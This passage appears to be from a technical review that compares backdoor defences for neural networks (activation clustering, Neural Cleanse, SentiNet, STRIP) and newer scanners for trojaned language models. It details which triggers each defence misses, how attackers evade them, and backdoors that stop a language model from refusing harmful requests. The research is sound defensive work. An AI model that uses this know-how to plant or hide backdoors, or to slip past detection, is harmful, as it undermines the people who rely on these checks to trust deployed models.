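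*Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) reports results for Neural Cleanse after the repair. When the trigger was a patch, the attack success rate fell from 95.03% to 1.27% and accuracy fell by 2.3 percentage points, for a rating of 0.957. When the trigger was a blended picture, the attack success rate stayed at 99.92% and accuracy didn't change, so Neural Cleanse probably found no trojan and repaired nothing. The blended-picture model's accuracy and attack success rate before the repair match those of the Hello Kitty model on which Li and colleagues tested BDFirewall. If it was the same model, the data was CIFAR-10 and the trigger was 80% transparent.

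The table puts these results beside those for warping.

| Defence and test | Measure | Patch | Blended picture | Warp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering, Zhang and colleagues, CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 5% poison | Poison caught / clean samples flagged | 96.8% / 0.1% | 2.3% / 7.7% | 85.1% / 0% |
| Activation clustering, same study, second dataset | Poison caught / clean samples flagged | 96.4% / 0.2% | 0% / 0.2% | 0% / 0.1% |
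| SCAn, same study, CIFAR-10 | Poison caught / clean samples flagged | 96.0% / 0% | 99.2% / 0% | 66.3% / 0% |
| Activation clustering, *NCCR*, GTSRB, ResNet-34 | Detection score | 0.999 | 0.998 | not given |
| STRIP, same study, GTSRB | Detection score | 0.980 | 0.706 | not given |
| Neural Cleanse repair, *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* | Attack success before and after | 95.0%, 1.3% | 99.9%, 99.9% | 89.7%, 7.5% |

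The second dataset was probably GTSRB, though Zhang and colleagues label it both GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet. On that dataset, activation clustering missed the blended picture and the warp completely.

Zhang and colleagues trace such failures to how strongly the trojan affects the network. Across several attacks and detectors, detection performance had a correlation of 0.71 with the size of the change that a trigger causes in the most affected neurons. They changed the training so that the network had to keep working when its weights shifted slightly, which makes the neurons involved in the trojan respond more strongly. With this training, activation clustering caught 98.8% of samples containing the blended picture on CIFAR-10, but it also flagged 11.9% of clean samples. On the second dataset, it caught 99.7% and flagged 0.2% of clean samples. The defender has to train the network this way from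 the start, but this adds little burden because activation clustering already requires training a network on the suspect data.

SCAn's results on warped samples are mixed. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it caught 66.3% of them on CIFAR-10 and none on the second dataset. *SCR* reports detection rates between 90.0% and 99.8% in three tests with poisoning rates of 1% or 5%.

*BeniFul* (2024) likewise says that STRIP is weak against warps because warps depend on the image's content, and that it is effective against patches and overlays. Results in *NCCR* cast doubt on the claim about overlays. STRIP's score on traffic signs fell from 0.980 for patches to 0.706 for blended pictures, 0.649 for simulated reflections and 0.629 for a wave pattern.

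*BackdoorMBTI* (2024) is an outlier. Its figures imply that STRIP caught 99% of warped samples while wrongly flagging about 21% of clean ones, but caught only 55% of patched samples while wrongly flagging about 7% of clean ones. They also imply that, for both triggers, activation clustering flagged about 45% of poisoned and clean samples alike, which would happen if the program discarded the smaller cluster in every class. The Neural Cleanse repair worked against both triggers but lowered accuracy from about 77% to 50%. The networks in this benchmark were weak before any defence, and these results probably reflect the set-up more than the methods.

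Results from 2025 and 2026 cover Neural Cleanse better than the other three defences. Abad and colleagues ran it with default settings on trojaned MNIST and CIFAR-100 networks of several designs. Neural Cleanse and two later methods, BAN and Unicorn, generally detected successful patch attacks but missed an attack that leaves the labels of the poisoned images correct. Abad and colleagues also repeated one patch attack ten times for each of the other defences they tested. For more than half of those defences, the attack's success rate after the defence varied widely between runs, so small differences between single benchmark results mean little.

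In the same study, Abad and colleagues also tested SCALE-UP, the label-only successor to STRIP. On CIFAR-100, the average success rate of several attacks under SCALE-UP was 48.6% at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, and 84.3% at 20%. They deliberately left every defence untuned, and say this probably underrates several of them. However, a buyer who doesn't know the trigger would have little information for tuning them.

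*CLIP-Inspector* tested Neural Cleanse on a CLIP model with a warp trojan. The pattern that Neural Cleanse reconstructed for the target class had a norm about 13,200 below those of the other classes. The gap in the clean model was only about 7,500, so the warp leaves a trace.

SentiNet is missing from all these results. The test by Tang and colleagues seems to be the only independent one that compares it directly with the other three defences.

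### Strong triggers help STRIP and hurt Neural Cleanse

*TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested STRIP and Neural Cleanse against eight attacks on CIFAR-10, with ten trojaned networks per attack. The triggers were opaque and mostly 3 × 3 pixels. The table gives STRIP's detection rate at a false rejection rate of 5%, and the average Neural Cleanse anomaly index, which counts as a detection if it is above 2.

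| Attack | STRIP: trojaned images caught | Neural Cleanse: anomaly index |
|---|---|---|
| Plain patch | 7% | 3.08 |
| Patch designed to excite chosen neurons | 13% | 2.69 |
| Reflection of another picture | 34% | 2.48 |
| Patch in a random position | 27% | 2.44 |
| Trojan designed to survive retraining | 91% | 2.12 |
| Trojan with disguised activations | 7% | 2.67 |
| Trigger and network optimised together | 99% | 1.66 |
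| Extra module added to the network | 10% | 0.04 |

STRIP and Neural Cleanse have nearly opposite strengths, except against the extra module, which hardly changes the original network. STRIP worked well only on the two attacks with the lowest Neural Cleanse anomaly indices. Pang and colleagues conclude that these two triggers dominate the blended images, which STRIP requires. Neural Cleanse reconstructed larger patterns for them, with norms of 7.5 and 8.6, compared with 5.0 for the plain patch. The true trigger's norm was 9, so these networks apparently needed most of the trigger, and the search found no much smaller pattern that worked. Running both defences would therefore cover more attacks than running either alone.

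STRIP's 7% detection rate on plain patches is barely above its 5% false alarm rate and far below the near-perfect results of Gao and colleagues. Pang and colleagues used 64 blends per image, so too few blends can't be the main reason for the gap. Their plain patch worked on 93.3% of images, whereas most triggers in the original STRIP tests worked on nearly all, so the networks may have learned a weaker response to the patch. Whatever the cause, a trigger can work well by itself and still lose its effect when its image is blended with another.

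Neural Cleanse took about 30 minutes per network in these tests, and STRIP took 0.18 seconds per image. The benchmark also includes activation clustering, but Pang and colleagues left it out of their comparison.

### Has anyone varied the size alone?

The comparisons of patches, blended pictures and warps can't isolate the effect of trigger size, because the triggers also differ in transparency and pattern. A few studies have varied size while keeping other settings fixed, but none has tested all four defences this way.

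Pang and colleagues compared 3 × 3 and 6 × 6 pixel triggers at 0% and 80% transparency. STRIP was somewhat less effective against the larger ones. This contradicts the idea that larger triggers should be easier for STRIP to detect, but the larger trigger covered only 3.5% of the image, and STRIP detected most of these attacks so poorly that its detection rate had little room to fall. Size mattered more when the attacker knew about the defence. STRIP's detection rate fell by more than 85 percentage points against a 6 × 6 trigger tuned to evade it, and Pang and colleagues found that larger triggers generally made such tuning more effective because they gave the attacker more pixels to adjust. They also varied trigger size for Neural Cleanse, but both sizes were well below the limits its inventors found.

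*Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) confirms that size limit for a different kind of attack, in which the attacker edits the weights directly. On handwritten digits, enlarging the trigger was enough to evade Neural Cleanse. An attacker could also evade it with a small trigger by accepting a success rate 10 to 30% lower.

Tang and colleagues came closest to a controlled test of activation clustering on images. They varied only the size and position of a square source-specific trigger on traffic signs. The activations of poisoned and clean samples overlapped most when the square was small and in the centre of the image, and they were hardest to separate at 2 × 2 pixels. Tang and colleagues measured the distance between the two groups but did not run activation clustering on each size. Still, the result agrees with the radio-signal experiment, where larger triggers were easier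 to detect.

Transparency has a clearer effect than size. Zhang and colleagues weakened their attacks by cutting the poisoning rate for a patch from 5% to 1% and the strength of a whole-image overlay from 0.2 to 0.1. The average AUROC of activation clustering and SCAn fell from about 0.98 to about 0.7, although both triggers stayed the same size. So when activation clustering misses a whole-image trigger, the cause is more likely to be the trigger's transparency than its size. So far, only SentiNet's inventors have tested it against triggers of different sizes.

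## Text, audio and language models

Trigger size and transparency describe images and have to be adapted for other inputs. In audio, the trigger's length and loudness correspond fairly well to size and transparency. In text, size becomes the number of trigger words or their share of the whole. Ten trigger words make up about 7% of a 150-word complaint but more than a third of a short tweet. Transparency has no direct equivalent in text, because a word is either present or absent. The closest match to a faint trigger covering a whole image is a writing style or sentence structure used throughout the text, without any fixed words.

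The distinction between offline and run-time checks is the same for text and audio as for images. Activation clustering needed little adapting because it compares activations rather than pixels, and it worked on film reviews in its inventors' tests. STRIP needs a new way to mix two inputs, and trigger reconstruction needs a new kind of search.

### STRIP for text and speech

*Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2019) extends STRIP to text and audio under the name STRIP-ViTA (for vision, text and audio). STRIP-ViTA differs from the image version only in how the defender alters the N copies of each input.

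For audio, the defender adds a randomly chosen clean recording to the incoming one. Two texts can't be added together, so the defender instead replaces 70% of the words in each copy of the incoming text, at random positions. The replacements are the words in a clean text with the highest TF-IDF scores, meaning they are frequent in that text but rare in others. These words best indicate a text's subject, so they are the most likely to change the label.

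Film reviews have only two labels, positive and negative, so about half of all clean reviews share the incoming review's label. Words from those reviews push the prediction towards that same label, so for this task STRIP-ViTA takes the new words only from reviews with the opposite label. At a false rejection rate of 3%, this cut the false acceptance rate from 10.3% to 2.05%.

The table gives the main results with N = 100. An LSTM is a network that processes a sequence in order, and a spectrogram is a picture of a sound's frequencies over time.

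| Task | Network | Trigger | FAR at 5% FRR | FAR at 3% FRR | FAR at 1% FRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 labels | LSTM | 7 words | 0.65% | 2.05% | 7.10% |
| Consumer complaints, 10 labels | LSTM | 10 words | 1.30% | 3.50% | 19.6% |
| Consumer complaints, 10 labels | Convolutional | 10 words | 0.05% | 0.15% | 6.10% |
| Spoken digits, 10 labels | Convolutional | 1 second of noise | 4.05% | 5.30% | 7.10% |
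| Spoken digits, 10 labels | Convolutional, on spectrograms | 1 second of noise | 4.65% | 5.45% | 7.80% |

These results are worse than those for images, where STRIP missed few or no triggers at an FRR of 1%. Gao and colleagues report average FARs of 1.1% for text and 3.55% for audio at an FRR of 3%. The text average appears to leave out the LSTM trained on complaints, and including it raises the average to 1.9%. The audio figure covers only the first network and excludes triggered recordings on which the attack failed. With the same exclusion, the average for both networks is 4.5%.

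The check is fast enough for most uses. With N = 20, it took 49 milliseconds for a film review, compared with 12 for an ordinary prediction. With N = 10, it took 2.6 milliseconds for a spoken digit, compared with 1.6.

The noise in the main audio test lasted the full 1,000 milliseconds of the recording, making it the audio counterpart of a whole-image trigger. Gao and colleagues also tried noise lasting 300, 500 and 700 milliseconds. STRIP-ViTA generally did best on the 300- and 1,000-millisecond triggers, which also had the highest attack success rates, so duration mattered less than how well the trigger worked. The researchers did not vary loudness because they considered transparency inapplicable to sound. That is hard to accept, because an attacker can add noise at any volume, and the clean recording that STRIP-ViTA adds could drown out a quiet trigger.

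### Does replacing words break a long trigger?

Replacing words may usually leave a one-word trigger in place but break a long phrase, depending on how many words the defender replaces. For example, a ten-word complaint might contain either the single trigger word "buggy" or a three-word trigger phrase.

| Words replaced | One-word trigger survives | Whole phrase survives | At least one word of the phrase survives |
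|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 90% | 70% | 100% |
| 7 of 10 | 30% | 0.8% | 71% |

STRIP-ViTA replaces 70% of the words in each copy, which removes a one-word trigger from most copies. A longer trigger phrase almost never survives whole, but part of it usually does. It is therefore easier to detect than a single word if the network responds to a few of its words, and harder if the network needs the complete phrase.

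Gao and colleagues tested triggers of 1 to 15 words on the complaints, and the FAR fell overall as the trigger got longer. This suggests that a few surviving words were enough to activate the trojan. However, the trigger words were scattered through the text, so the trigger did not depend on an intact phrase. The one-word trigger also worked on only 69.9% of texts, while all the longer ones worked on at least 97%, so many of the one-word triggers counted as missed may have been harmless.

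In *RAP*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) ran a fairer comparison on BERT, a widely used text model. They used either one rare word or one ordinary sentence of 10 to 14 words as the trigger, and set STRIP's threshold for an FRR of 1%. For each test, they also chose the share of replaced words that gave the best detection, which a real defender couldn't do without knowing the trigger.

| Texts | One-word trigger missed | Share replaced | Sentence missed | Share replaced |
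|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.9% | 40% | 27.8% | 5% |
| Yelp reviews | 31.4% | 60% | 31.0% | 5% |
| Amazon reviews | 5.1% | 5% | 1.4% | 5% |
| Tweets | 10.8% | 5% | 29.9% | 5% |
| Jigsaw comments | 72.8% | 70% | 82.8% | 60% |

The sentence trigger was harder to detect on three datasets, easier on one and about the same on the other, so length alone doesn't predict the outcome. On four of the five datasets, STRIP worked best against sentences at the smallest replacement share Yang and colleagues tried, which supports the idea that replacing words breaks up the trigger. When 5% of words are replaced, a 14-word sentence stays whole in about half the copies, but at 40% it does so in fewer than one in a thousand. No single setting suits both kinds of trigger, and the defender doesn't know which kind to expect.

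The paper's own method, RAP, adds a word to the text instead of replacing any. The defender picks a rare word and adjusts the numbers that represent it in the model until adding the word to a clean text noticeably lowers the probability of the label the defender wants to protect. Adding it to a triggered text hardly changes that probability. RAP missed at most 1.35% of triggered texts in 14 of 15 tests and 9.67% in the other. It runs the model twice per text instead of 21 times, but the defender needs internal access to the model and must know which label to protect.

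Triggers without fixed words are even harder for STRIP to detect. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) tested it against an attack that rewrites each text into a particular sentence structure. STRIP never caught more than half of the triggered texts. Replacing words at random can easily destroy a sentence structure, much as blending destroys a warp in an image.

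### Why language models have no list of labels

Neural Cleanse runs one search per label, which is feasible for 43 traffic signs. A large language model, however, writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the attacker's target could be any 20-token sentence from a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, Neural Cleanse would need more than 10⁸⁹ searches.

A trojan can also make a model obey any harmful request, so its triggered answers vary with the request instead of repeating a fixed sentence. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probe before You Talk* that trigger reconstruction relies on the target being the same for every input.

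Finding the trigger is also harder. Neural Cleanse searches by adjusting pixels in small steps, which isn't possible with words. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of possible triggers at about 30,000ᵏ for a trigger of k tokens, or 27 trillion for three tokens. Its method starts from promising single tokens and adds others one by one. *CSO-LLM* (2026) compared several such searches. Some older ones recovered a one-token trigger in certain settings, but they fell much further behind the best method on a three-token phrase. Both studies used language models as classifiers, so the searches still had target labels.

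STRIP uses entropy to measure stability, which suits a classifier because low entropy means the decision is firm. A language model also gives probabilities for its next token, but their entropy is a poor measure of whether the whole answer is stable. If a trojan stops a model from refusing harmful requests, its triggered answers might begin with "Sure", "First" or "To" with equal probability, for an entropy of 1.58 bits, while its refusals nearly all begin with "I", for an entropy near zero. STRIP flags low entropy, so it would flag the requests without the trigger. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), where the trigger was the length of the prompt, a version of STRIP based on the first token had little signal to detect when that length had to fall within a narrow range.

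### Scanning a language model before use

BAIT, a scanner from 2025, looks for the attacker's target text instead of the trigger. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the possible first word of the target. It places the token after various clean prompts and checks whether the model continues the same way each time. A trojaned model given the right first token tends to complete the target even without the trigger. The search therefore needs only one starting point per token, but the target has to be a fixed text.

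BAIT reads only the model's output probabilities. According to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), it achieved an average AUROC of 0.98 on 153 models, compared with about 0.61 for earlier methods. Some of these models came from the TrojAI programme and had random sentences of 5 to 20 words as triggers, as the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* describes. BAIT never reconstructs the trigger, so the trigger's length should matter little.

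A scanner from Microsoft recovers the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that trojaned models memorise their poisoned training examples and can be made to repeat them. To use the scanner, the defender needs the model's files but no training data, clean model or knowledge of the trigger.

The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's message and lets it continue in 510 different ways. The output often includes whole poisoned examples. The scanner collects the strings that recur most, cuts them into pieces of two, five or ten tokens, and places each piece before a few ordinary questions. It looks for pieces that make the answer more predictable and unlike the model's normal one, and that the network processes almost separately from the question. Finally, it tests how much the ten best candidates change the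 model's behaviour.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) that repeated a hostile phrase when given a five-token trigger, and five of six that wrote insecure code when given an eight-token one. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is encouraging but thin evidence, since a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still pass all 13 about one time in 18. The final test also requires some idea of what the trojan makes the model do. For insecure code, Bullwinkel and colleagues used a program that finds software vulnerabilities, which wouldn't detect a trojan that spreads propaganda.

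On three of the same groups of models, BAIT's detection rates were 43%, 77% and 92%, compared with 67%, 83% and 100% for the new scanner. (BAIT's percentages match fractions with denominators of 7 and 13, but the groups contained 6 and 12 trojaned models, so each denominator may include a clean model.) On a fourth group, BAIT did not finish within 24 hours.

The scanner can sometimes expose a long trigger from a fragment of it, much as Neural Cleanse can find a pattern far smaller than the one the attacker stamped. In the smallest models, one of the five tokens set off the trojan about half the time, and in an eight-billion-parameter model, three or more usually did. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could train the model to ignore incomplete triggers.

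### Triggers that are meanings rather than strings

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 trojaned language models with up to 70 billion parameters. The triggers ranged from a single token to a youthful writing style or the mention of a particular person. Unlike the Microsoft team, they assumed the defender knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for. Gradient-guided searches never recovered a trigger, but found jailbreaks, strings that make a model misbehave without the planted trigger.

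A simpler test did better. The researchers tried the real trigger and about 24,000 random tokens on each model, then ranked them by how often they caused the misbehaviour. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. But the researchers had put the trigger in the pool, so the test measures whether a defender would recognise it, not find it. Even recognition failed on some models. One safety classifier changed its answer for 97% of the random tokens, and in another case the trigger ranked 345th.

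Triggers based on meaning can spread beyond what the attacker intended. Hughes and colleagues trained one model to misbehave in response to various ways of referring to Joe Biden, and the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered the misbehaviour, up to 97% of the time. This gives a defender more chances to find the trojan by chance. Reconstructing the trigger's meaning is still difficult. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work back from a known misbehaviour to triggers such as "the year is 2028". They succeeded on models with toy trojans but failed in more realistic settings.

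### Checking prompts and answers during use

*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a run-time check that examines the model's answer but not the prompt. The check relies on how often the attacker's target is repeated in training. With 10,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned, and three passes through the data, the model sees the target 3,000 times and each clean example three times. It then outputs the target with near certainty. ConfGuard stops the answer if more than ten tokens in a row each have a probability above 0.99.

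The defender needs only the probability of each token the model chooses, which many commercial services provide. The check increases the average time per answer from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds. Wang and colleagues tested it on three models, using rare words, a fixed sentence structure, and prompts rewritten in the style of the Bible, Shakespeare or poetry as triggers. In the main tests, it caught at least 93% of triggered answers, and the structure and style triggers were no harder to detect than the rare words. It wrongly flagged an average of 1.4% to 18.6% of clean answers, depending on the model and dataset, and 27.6% in the worst single result. When the researchers tried two other target sentences on one of the models, the lowest detection rate was 83.5%, for a rare-word trigger.

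The tests used only fixed targets, such as a command that downloads a malicious program. A target that is shorter than ten tokens or varies between prompts would probably not produce the long run of near-certain tokens that ConfGuard detects.

BEAT, Yi and colleagues' method, covers one important kind of trojan with a varying target, the kind that stops the model from refusing harmful requests. The defender keeps a harmful request that the model reliably refuses and attaches each incoming prompt to it. The model answers the combination ten times, and BEAT compares the opening words with those of its answers to the harmful request alone. The model still refuses when the incoming prompt is ordinary, but a trigger makes many of the refusals disappear. Like STRIP, BEAT relies on the trigger still working when the defender mixes in other content, though it detects the trigger from answers that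 change rather than predictions that stay the same.

BEAT needs only the text of the model's answers. Its triggers ranged from one word to a 33-word passage from *Romeo and Juliet*, and it caught all of them at a false alarm rate of 5%, including on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. Trigger length made no visible difference. A trigger based on sentence structure was somewhat harder to detect, lowering the AUROC from an average of 0.996 to 0.937. Using three harmful requests instead of one raised it to 0.965. Yi and colleagues suggest the score fell because joining two texts can disturb the structure that serves as the trigger. BEAT would miss a trojan that inserts insecure code or slants answers about a politician, because the model would still refuse harmful requests.

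## The four defences side by side

Near the end of the STRIP paper, Gao and colleagues printed a table comparing their method with the other three.

| Defence | Model access | Run-time | Computation cost | Time overhead | Depends on trigger size | Needs trojaned samples | Detection capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | White-box | No | Moderate | Moderate | No | Yes | F1 score nearly 100% |
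| Neural Cleanse | Black-box | No | High | High | Yes | No | 100% |
| SentiNet | Black-box | Yes | Moderate | Moderate | Yes | No | 5.74% FAR, 6.04% FRR |
| STRIP | Black-box | Yes | Low | Low | No | No | 0.46% FAR, 1% FRR |

The run-time column is correct. Most of the others contain an entry that is wrong or easy to misread.

### Access to the model and the data

Gao and colleagues use white-box to mean access to the model's inner neurons, so SentiNet, which reads activations, is white-box. Neural Cleanse is harder to classify because its search adjusts only pixels and doesn't use the values of individual neurons. But each step needs the gradient of the loss with respect to those pixels, and computing it requires working backwards through every layer. Someone who can only send queries can't do that, and Wang and colleagues assume that the defender has the trained network. STRIP is the only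 one of the four that a customer of an online service could run as published.

The "Yes" for activation clustering under trojaned samples means that the defender needs the suspect training set, not a collection of known attacks. The defender doesn't have to know which samples are poisoned, or whether any are. The table has no column for clean data, which every defence except activation clustering needs.

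Gao and colleagues also write in the accompanying text that Neural Cleanse uses one global threshold, which users must find by training clean and trojaned reference models. The Neural Cleanse paper doesn't support this. The threshold of 2 comes from an assumption about normal distributions, and the median and spread come from the labels of the model under inspection. On the traffic-sign model described earlier, this gave a cut-off norm of about 38, and another model would have a different one. A user might still want reference models to check that the search works on a given kind of network, since it often failed on deep ones.

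### Four accuracy figures for three kinds of object

The last column can't be used to rank the defences because the figures don't all measure the same thing. The F1 score for activation clustering is calculated over training samples, the 100% for Neural Cleanse over models, and the error rates for SentiNet and STRIP over incoming images.

The number of test cases also differs greatly. Neural Cleanse caught all six of its trojaned models, but a detector that misses 39% of trojaned models would still catch six out of six about one time in 20. STRIP's figures come from 2,000 trojaned images per model, but all 2,000 carry the same trigger and go through the same network, so they are weak evidence of how STRIP would perform on another trigger or network. That may be why independent results for STRIP vary so much.

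The two false rejection rates also have different origins. SentiNet's is a measurement. STRIP's 1% is a setting that the defender chooses.

Gao and colleagues averaged three tests of SentiNet, which gave a FAR of 5.74% and an FRR of 6.04%. In the final version of their paper, Chou and colleagues report that SentiNet caught 96.22% of attacks and accepted 95.36% of clean inputs on average, for a FAR of 3.78% and an FRR of 4.64%. These figures are consistent with an average of five tests. The lower rates don't show that the method got better, because the poor road-sign result makes up a fifth of the average instead of a third.

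According to a footnote to the table, SentiNet and STRIP were tested on different datasets. The only subject they had in common was road signs, and even those photographs came from different collections. On road signs, SentiNet missed 14.93% of attacks and STRIP missed none, but STRIP's average seems to exclude that test.

### Trigger size is not a yes-or-no property

A defender cannot tell from a "Yes" in the size column whether a defence will catch a particular trigger. SentiNet caught 98.5% of adversarial patches that covered a quarter of the picture. Neural Cleanse detected even larger triggers on YouTube Face, but on traffic signs an opaque sticker covering a quarter of the picture was too large for it to detect.

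The two "No" entries also rest on unequal evidence. The STRIP paper tested a trigger that covered the whole image, but its entry for activation clustering must be an inference from how that method works. The corrected table below marks each size entry accordingly, and takes these entries from the inventors' own experiments.

| | Activation clustering | Neural Cleanse | SentiNet | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
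| What it inspects | Every training sample | The finished model, label by label | Every incoming image | Every incoming image |
| When | Before deployment | Before deployment | During use | During use |
| Data needed | The suspect training set | Correctly labelled clean images | Clean images | Clean images, without labels |
| Model access | Activations | Gradients | Activations and gradients | Class probabilities |
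| Largest trigger tested | Sticky note on a road sign, size not given | At least 39% of the image (measured) | Over 35% of the image (measured on adversarial patches) | Whole image at 70% transparency (measured) |
| Size at which detection failed | No limit (inferred) | Above 18% on digits, 19% on traffic signs, 39% on faces (measured) | Above about 35%, with a partly transparent patch (measured on adversarial patches, inferred for trojans) | No limit at 70% transparency (measured) or at others (inferred) |
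| Cost | One training run and one pass over the data | 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours for 1,283 labels | 7.6 to 23.3 seconds per image | 6.1 milliseconds per image with ten blends |

In later experiments, Neural Cleanse's limit was lower, at about 10% of the image in one test on traffic signs. The experiments also show that activation clustering and STRIP can miss whole-image triggers, probably because those triggers are faint or hard to separate from the picture. A defence with no size limit can therefore still miss a large trigger.

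### One-time and recurring costs

Gao and colleagues rate the computation required by Neural Cleanse as high and by SentiNet as moderate. For most deployed systems, SentiNet would require more in total, because it runs on every image while Neural Cleanse runs once per model. The table below shows how many images each run-time check could process in the time of one Neural Cleanse scan. It uses 6.125 milliseconds per image for STRIP and SentiNet's faster time of 7.6 seconds.

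| Neural Cleanse scan | Duration | STRIP checks in that time | SentiNet checks in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 traffic signs | About 9 minutes | 88,000 | 71 |
| 1,283 faces, shortened scan | 1.3 hours | 760,000 | 620 |
| 1,283 faces, full scan | 5.2 hours | 3.1 million | 2,500 |
| 2,622 faces, full scan | Up to 17 days | 240 million | 190,000 |

These comparisons are only illustrative, since the models and hardware differ. Wang and colleagues timed the 5.2-hour scan on an Nvidia Titan X with an eight-layer face recogniser, and Gao and colleagues ran STRIP on a Tesla K80 with a 20-layer traffic-sign network. The STRIP figure is also based on ten blends per image, but most of STRIP's published error rates come from 100 blends. With 100 blends, STRIP would check only about 300,000 images in 5.2 hours.

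For a camera that takes 100,000 pictures a day, STRIP with ten blends needs about ten minutes of computing daily, so after a month it has used as much computing time as the full 5.2-hour scan. SentiNet would need almost nine days of computing for each day's pictures. A faster machine might take 2.5 seconds per image, but it would still need almost three days to process a day's pictures. Without many machines, SentiNet suits a door that opens a few hundred times a day better than a camera that runs constantly.

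An owner who retrains the model every week has to repeat the scan every week. At 100,000 pictures a day, STRIP takes about 71 minutes of computing a week, close to the 1.3 hours that the shortened face scan takes.

If a defender already plans to train a network on the data, activation clustering adds only one pass over the training set and the clustering itself. Exclusionary reclassification adds another training run. Chen and colleagues released activation clustering in IBM's open-source Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, so the defender doesn't have to implement it.

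Reviewing the alarms from a run-time check may well take longer than running it. STRIP needs about 1.7 hours of computing to check a million clean inputs, and at an FRR of 1% it raises 10,000 false alarms. If a person spends 30 seconds on each, reviewing them takes 83 hours. If the same traffic also contains 100 trojaned images and STRIP catches them all, fewer than one alarm in 100 is genuine. An FRR of 0.5% halves the time spent on false alarms, but in one of the original tests 1.5% of attacks then got through.

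An error in an offline check happens only once, but it has larger consequences. A false alarm from activation clustering discards a batch of good training data, and one from Neural Cleanse can lead a buyer to reject a sound model.

### A defender who owns the training data

An organisation that collects its own data and trains its own network can run all four defences. Activation clustering is the natural starting point because it is the only one that can remove the poisoned samples before the final model is trained. It also lets the defender inspect those samples and see the real trigger.

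STRIP can also help at this stage. Gao and colleagues suggest that a defender who holds trojaned samples could run STRIP on them offline and look closely at those with extremely low entropy. This check is meant for source-specific triggers, which the usual run-time threshold tends to miss. At ten blends per image, STRIP would take under four minutes to process the 35,288 training images in Wang and colleagues' traffic-sign set.

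Large opaque triggers are the least dangerous to this defender. Activation clustering should find them unless the poison makes up a tiny share of its class or around half of it, and STRIP can catch those it misses once the model is in use. A faint picture laid over the whole image is more dangerous if the attacker poisons only a few samples. Activation clustering and STRIP have both missed such pictures, though Neural Cleanse may still catch them. Warped images can also get past activation clustering and STRIP.

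Owning the data doesn't help if the attack came by another route. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review that matches routes of attack to possible defences, lists offline inspection of the data only for attacks on data collection. One of the other attacks it describes is placed in the code that computes the training loss, which a developer may have taken from a public library. The code makes triggered samples during training, without needing access to the data beforehand. Activation clustering would then be inspecting a clean dataset, so the owner would have to rely on the other three defences, like someone who had downloaded the model.

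### A defender who downloaded the weights

A user with the model's files and some clean images can run Neural Cleanse, SentiNet and STRIP. Neural Cleanse is the only one of these designed to determine whether a model has a trojan before it goes into service. It suits small opaque triggers and models with a fair number of labels.

Suppose the trigger is a set of opaque stickers that imitate graffiti and cover half of a road sign. Neural Cleanse and SentiNet would probably both miss it, because it is well above the sizes Neural Cleanse could detect on traffic signs and above the size at which SentiNet started to fail. STRIP would probably detect it, but only when somebody drives up to the sign, so the user may unknowingly deploy the trojaned model and find out during the attack.

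A faint trigger that covers the whole image might escape Neural Cleanse, STRIP and SentiNet. Results on such triggers conflict for Neural Cleanse and are uneven for STRIP, and the SentiNet paper includes no tests of them. BAN, a newer offline method that disturbs the network's weights, would fill part of this gap, since it caught most triggers that warp the image or reduce its colours in the original paper's tests.

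In their later paper on text and audio, Gao and colleagues, who developed STRIP, describe Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS), a 2019 method that checks individual neurons for abnormal activation differences. ABS needs one clean input per label, and they list its independence from trigger size as an advantage. However, it relies on the strong assumption that a single neuron activates the target label. It also assumes that each label has at most one trigger, so an attacker could evade it by planting two for the same label.

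Whoever trained a downloaded model may have trained it to pass these checks. The attack that raises the entropies STRIP measures is an example, but the user might notice it when measuring clean images to set the threshold.

### A defender who can only send queries

A customer of an online service can't run activation clustering or Neural Cleanse, and can't run SentiNet without replacing Grad-CAM. The customer can run STRIP if the service returns probabilities, but needs a detector such as SCALE-UP or TeCo if the service returns only a label.

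STRIP queries the model on 10 to 100 blends of each image, so checking a million images would take this customer 10 to 100 million extra queries, which would cost money if the service charges per query. The customer could save money by checking only images that lead to something important, such as a door unlocking.

STRIP should catch large opaque triggers here as well. The customer remains exposed to warps and many faint pictures, and lacks access to the activations or gradients that other methods use to find them. DeBackdoor, the query-only search described earlier, can partly fill this gap if the customer runs it before relying on the service. It did well on blended whole-image triggers and worst on large opaque patches, which is roughly the opposite of STRIP's pattern. Using both therefore makes sense, provided the trigger is of a type on DeBackdoor's list.

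None of the tests covers the provider replacing the model, which can happen at any time, possibly without the customer ever hearing about it. The results of an offline search then apply to a model that is no longer in use. STRIP keeps running, but its threshold was set for the old model. Among the models in the STRIP paper, the threshold for an FRR of 1% ranged from 0.02 to 0.38 bits. The customer should therefore remeasure the entropies of the clean images from time to time.

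### What each kind of check can prevent

An offline check can prevent even the first attack, if activation clustering removes the poison or Neural Cleanse leads the user to reject the model. A run-time check has to stop every attempt, because one success may be all the attacker needs.

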